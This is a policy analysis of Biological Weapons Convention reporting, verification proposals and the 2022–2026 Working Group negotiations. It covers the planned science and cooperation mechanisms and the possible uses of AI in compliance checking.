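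A complete confidence-building measure return is not strong evidence of compliance, because nobody is responsible for comparing it with the state's actual activities. The Implementation Support Unit publishes participation figures but has neither the mandate nor the staff to analyse the contents of returns. States parties can question each other about their returns, but few seem to do so. A well-written false return would look much like an honest one, so an unchecked return does not verify compliance.

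### What 53 experts told Johns Hopkins

To find out why CBMs achieve so little, Shearer and his colleagues held 37 interviews with 53 people between May 2023 and January 2024. Thirty-eight of them worked on or with national delegations, and 15 were independent experts, including Jeremias and Zanders. The researchers used 73 codes to sort the answers by theme, then looked closely at the themes that came up most often or on which the two groups differed.

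Many interviewees described a vicious circle in which governments have little reason to put effort into their own returns because they see little value in the returns overall. Too few states submit them, the contents may be wrong and hardly anyone analyses them. Governments also disagree about whether they have to submit returns, because the Review Conference called the measures "politically binding" and only some delegations take that to mean they are obligatory.

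A state's first return takes the most work, because officials must find out which ministries and laboratories hold the information. In later years they can update the previous version. Of the 128 states parties that had submitted a first return by 2020, 88 submitted returns in at least half of the following years. According to the study, help with a first return could therefore have lasting effects. That is plausible, but the figures don't prove it, since governments that chose to start may already have been more willing to continue.

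Some delegations said the work had helped them understand their own laboratories and find gaps in their laws. This benefit does not depend on what other states do, and the researchers think it deserves more attention.

Interviewees complained that states parties have changed the forms little since the 1980s, and that much relevant research now happens in laboratories the forms may not capture. Russia has proposed adding military biological work abroad and animal vaccine plants to the forms. Several interviewees considered this politically motivated, and one would have liked the information but could not take the proposal seriously given the apparent motive.

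The study recommends helping states that are reporting for the first time, allowing states in practice to start with a single form, making more returns public and setting up a central capacity to analyse them. It also suggests a friendly way to follow up on unclear entries, well short of a formal Article V consultation. Much of this could begin without consensus, although new forms or an analysis unit within the Convention would probably need it.

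Seventeen of the 23 delegation interviews were with regular reporters, so the sample leans towards countries that already take part. About half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered. The researchers say that the results do not represent all states parties. The study is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but weaker evidence of why other states do not take part. No detailed CBWNet proposal on CBMs has been found, though Jeremias suggests in his slides that text mining could help compose and check the returns.

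### Inspection, peer review or continuous assessment

Better reports would not by themselves verify compliance. The UNIDIR collection by Lele and colleagues shows how far specialists differ on what should come next. Anastasia Malygina of Saint Petersburg State University wants mandatory reporting and an independent authority to check the reports. Jez Littlewood, a policy analyst in Canada, thinks verification can also be done nationally or regionally and need not treat every country alike.

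Unlike any voluntary scheme, a legally binding inspection system would oblige a government to admit inspectors, and a refusal would itself break the rules. The system would be expensive by the BWC's standards. The convention's meetings and secretariat cost about $2.1 million in 2023, while Revill puts the protocol body's planned budget at $53 million in today's money. Reaching agreement would be harder than finding the money. Zanders adds that only some of the BWC's members would join a new treaty at first, and that requiring particular countries to ratify it could keep it from ever entering into force.

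Voluntary transparency avoids this problem. In a peer review, a government invites foreign experts to examine its laws or visit a laboratory, without needing anyone else's consent. Such visits let states test methods and get used to having visitors. They provide the least information about the countries that worry others most, because a government with a secret programme can decline to take part or choose which site to show.

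Zakaria and Naik propose assessing compliance continuously instead of issuing a single verdict. States parties would first agree on requirements, such as oversight of risky research and disease surveillance. A designated body would then compare states' submissions under revised confidence-building measures with their reports to the World Health Organization, their reports under Security Council Resolution 1540 (which obliges states to keep biological weapons from terrorists) and open sources. Each state would receive one of five grades, from "fully compliant" to "incomplete compliance", and could appeal. A low grade would normally lead to an offer of help.

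This suits the many states that lack capacity, and it would mean someone reads the returns. However, the grades would mostly measure how well a state reports and regulates, so a government with excellent laws and a hidden weapons programme could get the highest grade. The two experts concede that their scheme cannot establish non-compliance, which they say requires investigating an outbreak. That condition is too narrow for the BWC, because a state breaks Article I as soon as it develops a weapon, even if no one falls ill. They also suggest restricting assistance funds for states that fail to report for several years, which could hurt governments that need help to report.

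Shearer and colleagues argue that confidence-building measures (CBMs) and verification can advance together, though they found that many people in the field fear progress on CBMs would reduce pressure for verification. Better CBM returns would give future inspectors information to check.

### Artificial intelligence in reporting and oversight

In September 2025 US President Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Zakaria and Naik list AI analysis of satellite images, trade data and scientific papers among possible measures.

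Smith and colleagues see more immediate use in office work, where a language model could extract facts from scanned CBM returns, draft text for officials to review and flag laboratories listed one year but not the next. In laboratories, software could search equipment and access records for unusual patterns. A shared digital ledger could show whether anyone had later altered a record, but not whether the original entry was true. When the SIPRI paper appeared in March 2026, states were not yet using such tools for their BWC reporting.

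Access to the returns is a practical obstacle. The ISU's website has offered automatic translation since 2024, but only for public returns, because the service runs on an outside company's software. Translating all the returns manually would cost an estimated $1 million a year. Governments that restrict their returns may not want an outside AI system to process them either.

Using AI to judge compliance is harder. The SIPRI researchers point out that much of the data is incomplete and that peaceful and prohibited work often look alike. A more capable model would find more patterns in such data but could not supply records that nobody kept. States would also need to know how the model reached its result. For this reason, INSS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, recommends interpretable outputs and common measures of performance. Russia and China,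 which have publicly questioned American compliance, would be unlikely to accept a warning from an American system that they could not examine. The BWC also has no agreed procedure for contesting such a warning.

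## The 2022 Review Conference and the institutions now under negotiation

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, after the pandemic had delayed it twice. Governments agreed on what to do next but did not complete the required review of how the BWC was working. On the last day they still disagreed on the final declaration, which normally goes through the treaty article by article, so the conference ended without one.

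The parties did agree on a work programme. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records their decision to create a Working Group open to all states parties, with 60 days of substantive meetings between 2023 and 2026. They asked it to recommend measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", on seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
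- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

They also wanted two permanent mechanisms, one for cooperation under Article X (paragraph 18 of the decisions) and one for reviewing science and advising states parties (paragraph 19). They told the group to recommend how to set these up. The group works by consensus, and the conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

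In *B-Waffen-Übereinkommen*, an article for the German journal Vereinte Nationen, Jakob (2023) calls the conference's outcome a moderate success. Expectations had been low because of the war in Ukraine and the general crisis of arms control. Russia's allegations against Ukraine and the United States made a joint declaration impossible, and Jakob thinks it unclear whether the parties would have agreed on the rest of the text. She regrets the loss of the declaration because the final document contains nothing on what COVID-19 meant for biological arms control. But verification was officially back on the agenda for the first time since 2001, and she sees governments from all regions moving away from dogmatic positions. She warns that a single state can always block progress under the consensus rule.

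### The breakdown of December 2024

*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) described three camps in the Working Group. China, Iran and Russia wanted a single legally binding treaty like the one under negotiation in the 1990s. The United States, Britain and the EU preferred to build on existing arrangements and opposed treating such a treaty as the only way forward. A large group of states from several regions was open to whatever could win agreement.

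The two mechanisms were the most developed part of the talks by then. The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, proposed a special conference in 2025 to establish them without waiting for the other topics. On the evening of 12 December 2024, a day before the fifth session ended, Russia interpreted the group's mandate in a way that ruled this out. Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, recounts the episode in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

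Russia relied on paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions, under which the group adopts a report "at the completion of its work". Read strictly, that wording could rule out an early decision on two items. Thirty-nine states, including Germany and the United States, argued for the opposite reading in a working paper.

Iran objected because it wanted the whole mandate carried out in a balanced way, and it told the session that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", as Guthrie reported. He judged that Iran was objecting on substance, while Russia seemed to be using procedure to prevent a discussion of substance. According to CBW Events, none of Russia's usual allies publicly endorsed what it had done.

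### From half a draft to 93.5 per cent

Meyer then combined all the topics in one draft report, which he circulated in October 2025. When the seventh session closed that December, delegations had agreed on about half the text, so they scheduled an extra session for February 2026. The agreed share rose from roughly 60 to 75 per cent during the week-long session, but Meyer said that what remained "may be the most difficult parts", according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

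The chair's drafts use green for text that delegations have agreed in a formal meeting and yellow for text agreed only in informal talks. After the ninth session in August 2026, green and yellow together made up 93.5 per cent of the text, according to a calculation by the secretariat for CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Most of the increase since February came from informal meetings between the sessions.

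The figure measures the length of the agreed text, not the difficulty of the remaining disputes. All agreement is also provisional, since no government has to stand by any paragraph if the whole report fails. On the first day in August, several delegations would not confirm wording they had accepted informally, and Meyer sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

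The tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026 and had five working days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video address to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The outcome was still open that day. The annual meeting of states parties on 14–16 December is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. That conference would have to approve the group's recommendations, again by consensus, before any new body could start work.

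### How the science mechanism would work

Article XII tells Review Conferences to take new science into account, but they meet only about every five years and deal with it briefly. Delegations at first debated whether a small panel or a body open to every state party should do this work continuously. They settled on a combination of the two. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes a science advisory mechanism with three parts:

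- **Review Group.** Each state party may nominate one expert. The group would meet for four days a year and carry out a first, broad review of the assigned topics.
- **Reporting Committee.** Up to 25 experts, serving as individuals and not as government representatives, would meet for six days a year. They would use the broad review to write findings and recommendations.
- **Temporary working groups.** Up to 15 people, including specialists from outside the mechanism, would study one narrow question for a limited time.

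The mechanism could advise states parties but not make decisions for them. Both standing bodies would adopt their reports by consensus and include minority views. Including those views would give a dissenting expert less reason to block a report, although one still could.

Some governments wanted annual reports, and others wanted only the Review Conference to consider the results. In August 2026 they agreed that the Review Group would report to states parties every year and that the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

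Choosing the 25 committee members has proved harder. Under a plan that gained support in February, governments would nominate candidates, the mechanism's chair would compile a list after consulting them, and the Review Conference would adopt the list as a package. Guthrie pointed out that somebody has to appoint the chair before the mechanism exists. In August the United States was the only delegation not to accept new wording on the experts' geographical and gender balance.

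Experts would have to disclose conflicts of interest to the chair, who would inform the other members and could ask the expert to step aside. Some delegates asked what would happen if an expert did not disclose a conflict, and feared that the rule would be ineffective without sanctions. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, replied that an expert caught hiding a conflict could lose reputation, future roles and funding. The October 2025 draft also let the chair and vice-chairs suspend or dismiss members who broke a code of conduct, but it did not specify whether failing to disclose a conflict would count as a breach.

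### Comparison with the chemical treaty's board

The Reporting Committee closely resembles the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which also has 25 members serving as individuals for no more than two consecutive terms. The criteria for choosing the committee's members are nearly the same as those in Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The two bodies differ mainly in who is in charge of them.

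| | BWC mechanism (2025 draft, with later changes) | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | The Review Conference, from governments' nominees | The Director-General, after consulting member states |
| Who receives the advice | States parties directly | The Director-General, who uses it to advise member states |
| Where every state can send an expert | The Review Group | No equivalent |
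| Who sets up temporary groups | States parties, provided none objects | The Director-General, after consulting the board |

The BWC has no Director-General, and its small secretariat has no comparable authority, so the drafters gave these powers to the states parties together. That may make the advice easier to accept for governments that distrust an expert panel chosen by someone else. It also lets one government delay the list of experts or prevent a temporary group from starting. The chemical treaty's board is better protected against this because its Director-General must consult governments but does not need them all to agree.

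### Where artificial intelligence comes in

Supporters of the mechanism cite AI as a reason why a review every five years is too slow. Opening the August session, Meyer cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and govern them. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) also counts AI-enabled risks among the threats that new measures must cover.

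Guthrie wrote in CBW Events in 2025 that governments can easily see that AI is advancing but need help to work out what that means for the Convention.

This argument supports a standing body well, but it gives less support to the one in the draft, because the Review Conference would still set the broad themes every five years. If an unexpected advance in AI came a year later, the experts might need the annual meeting of states parties to assign a new topic, or a temporary group to be set up. The annual meeting's powers are in dispute, and any government could block a temporary group. In February delegations did agree that a temporary group could meet at less than 60 days' notice if its members consented, which would help once the group existed.

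### Cooperation and its trust fund

The second mechanism would help states parties obtain training, laboratory equipment and better disease surveillance. Under the 2025 draft, a steering group of 20 states would select projects, and all states parties would approve them as one package at their annual meeting. A voluntary trust fund would pay for the projects. The draft encourages the poorest countries and small island states to cover 5 per cent of a project's cost and other recipients 10 per cent, down from a general rate of 15 per cent in a 2024 proposal.

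Many states insist that the two mechanisms advance together because they see Article X as their return for giving up biological weapons and accepting controls. According to CBW Events, a mechanism for Article X was also key to the 2022 consensus. Governments that care most about cooperation would lose leverage if the science mechanism came first. Drafters have even reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other.

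Neither mechanism would work without more staff. The 2025 draft would add three posts to the Implementation Support Unit's current four, whereas the 2024 proposals had called for adding six. In February delegations decided to leave the number blank until they know what the unit will have to do.

### What the draft would change on verification and reporting

The draft would have the Tenth Review Conference set up another open-ended working group, which any state party could join, to develop compliance and verification measures, but it would not itself create a verification system. The group would discuss on-site and off-site checks, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate alleged breaches, and whether the Convention needs its own organisation. The October 2025 text proposed 20 meeting days a year and a final report to the Eleventh Review Conference. Guthrie expects that conference in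 2032, so inspections are probably many years away even if everything goes to plan.

The draft goes further on confidence-building measures (CBMs):

- The secretariat would train officials and run a network of experts to help with returns.
- States that struggle with the forms could submit them step by step.
- Governments would review the forms once every five years.
- A new online platform would collect lessons from voluntary activities such as practice visits.

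Delegations agreed on this whole section in August. It would make a first return easier, but nobody would be responsible for checking whether returns are true, since the secretariat would compile only "factual information" about submissions.

### What governments still dispute

In August, Meyer set aside two connected questions so that other work could continue: how far the new bodies must act by consensus, and whether the annual meeting of states parties may take decisions between Review Conferences. Littlewood and Lentzos wrote in 2024 that China, Iran and Russia accepted only procedures that all states had agreed. Other delegations object that consensus gives each government a veto. The 2017 meeting set a precedent for a stronger annual meeting by adopting a work programme after the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on one.

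The rules do allow a vote, but states parties have never held one, and most hesitate because they might be in the minority next time. Guthrie reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder about using another forum, and he suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which could be used for investigations of alleged use and related scientific advice. However, it would not help with secret weapons programmes, and it has no equivalent of Article X to attract states that want cooperation.

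Guthrie thinks sanctions, which the drafts call "unilateral coercive measures", are probably the hardest issue. Iran has made them its main target, and the long-running dispute over refused exports is part of the same negotiation. India and Norway led talks on a compromise, and India supplied much of the wording, taking it from earlier BWC conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the end of August, delegations had accepted a paragraph on transfer restrictions but had not yet agreed on one of its sub-paragraphs.

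The United States objected to letting the cooperation fund take money from donors that are not states parties, while every other delegation that spoke on the point in plenary wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. India recalled that the fund was originally meant to be financed by compulsory contributions and that making them voluntary had already been a concession.

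In 2024, Iran regarded anything short of a legally binding agreement on verification as insufficient, and the United States proposed examining how to turn confidence-building measures into binding annual declarations. In August 2026, however, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft. It also wanted the new group to concentrate on Article I and on Article II, which requires states to destroy existing weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, including some that wanted verification to cover Article X too. India asked that any arrangement treat all states parties equally. In August, a compromise based on the prohibitions in Article I settled most of the list of topics.

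Some smaller disputes are mostly about recognition. The United States wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin code of conduct for scientists, which is named after the Chinese city. China had earlier wanted states to "endorse" the code, and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Russia pressed to keep its proposal on military laboratories abroad under consideration.

### What CBWNet's members recommend

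Barry de Vries of the network's Giessen team argues for strengthening the Convention in a February 2026 article for the Lieber Institute. He writes that AI, synthetic biology and remotely operated laboratories are spreading biological capabilities beyond large state facilities, which makes verification harder. He says states parties therefore need specialist advice on new technology, and describes a science review mechanism as one possible response. He rejects President Trump's suggestion that AI could soon carry out verification, and says states parties will have to negotiate any verification mechanism themselves.

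The draft would provide regular advice, which fits the first part of this well, but it falls short on the second because it offers only a mandate for more talks. De Vries does not say how states should choose experts or who should set their topics, and disputes over these questions have taken up most of the drafting time.

He thought the group was unlikely to agree on recommendations before the 2027 Review Conference, especially because of Russian obstruction. The progress since February makes that forecast less certain. The United States also raised objections in August, so Russia is no longer the only obstacle. Guthrie still names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, and the two countries' ministers agreed shortly before the August meeting to cooperate more closely on the Convention.

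Other proposals by network members match the draft less closely. Jakob and her co-authors oppose creating a rival to the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism. The 2025 draft would let the new working group consider "investigative measures" for any alleged breach, which could create such a rival if the measures covered attacks as well as suspected laboratories. The draft does not include Jeremias's idea of a separate treaty on AI, though the science mechanism could advise on AI without one.

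There is no evidence that CBWNet influenced the draft. Where the draft matches what its members wanted, many governments had asked for the same things.
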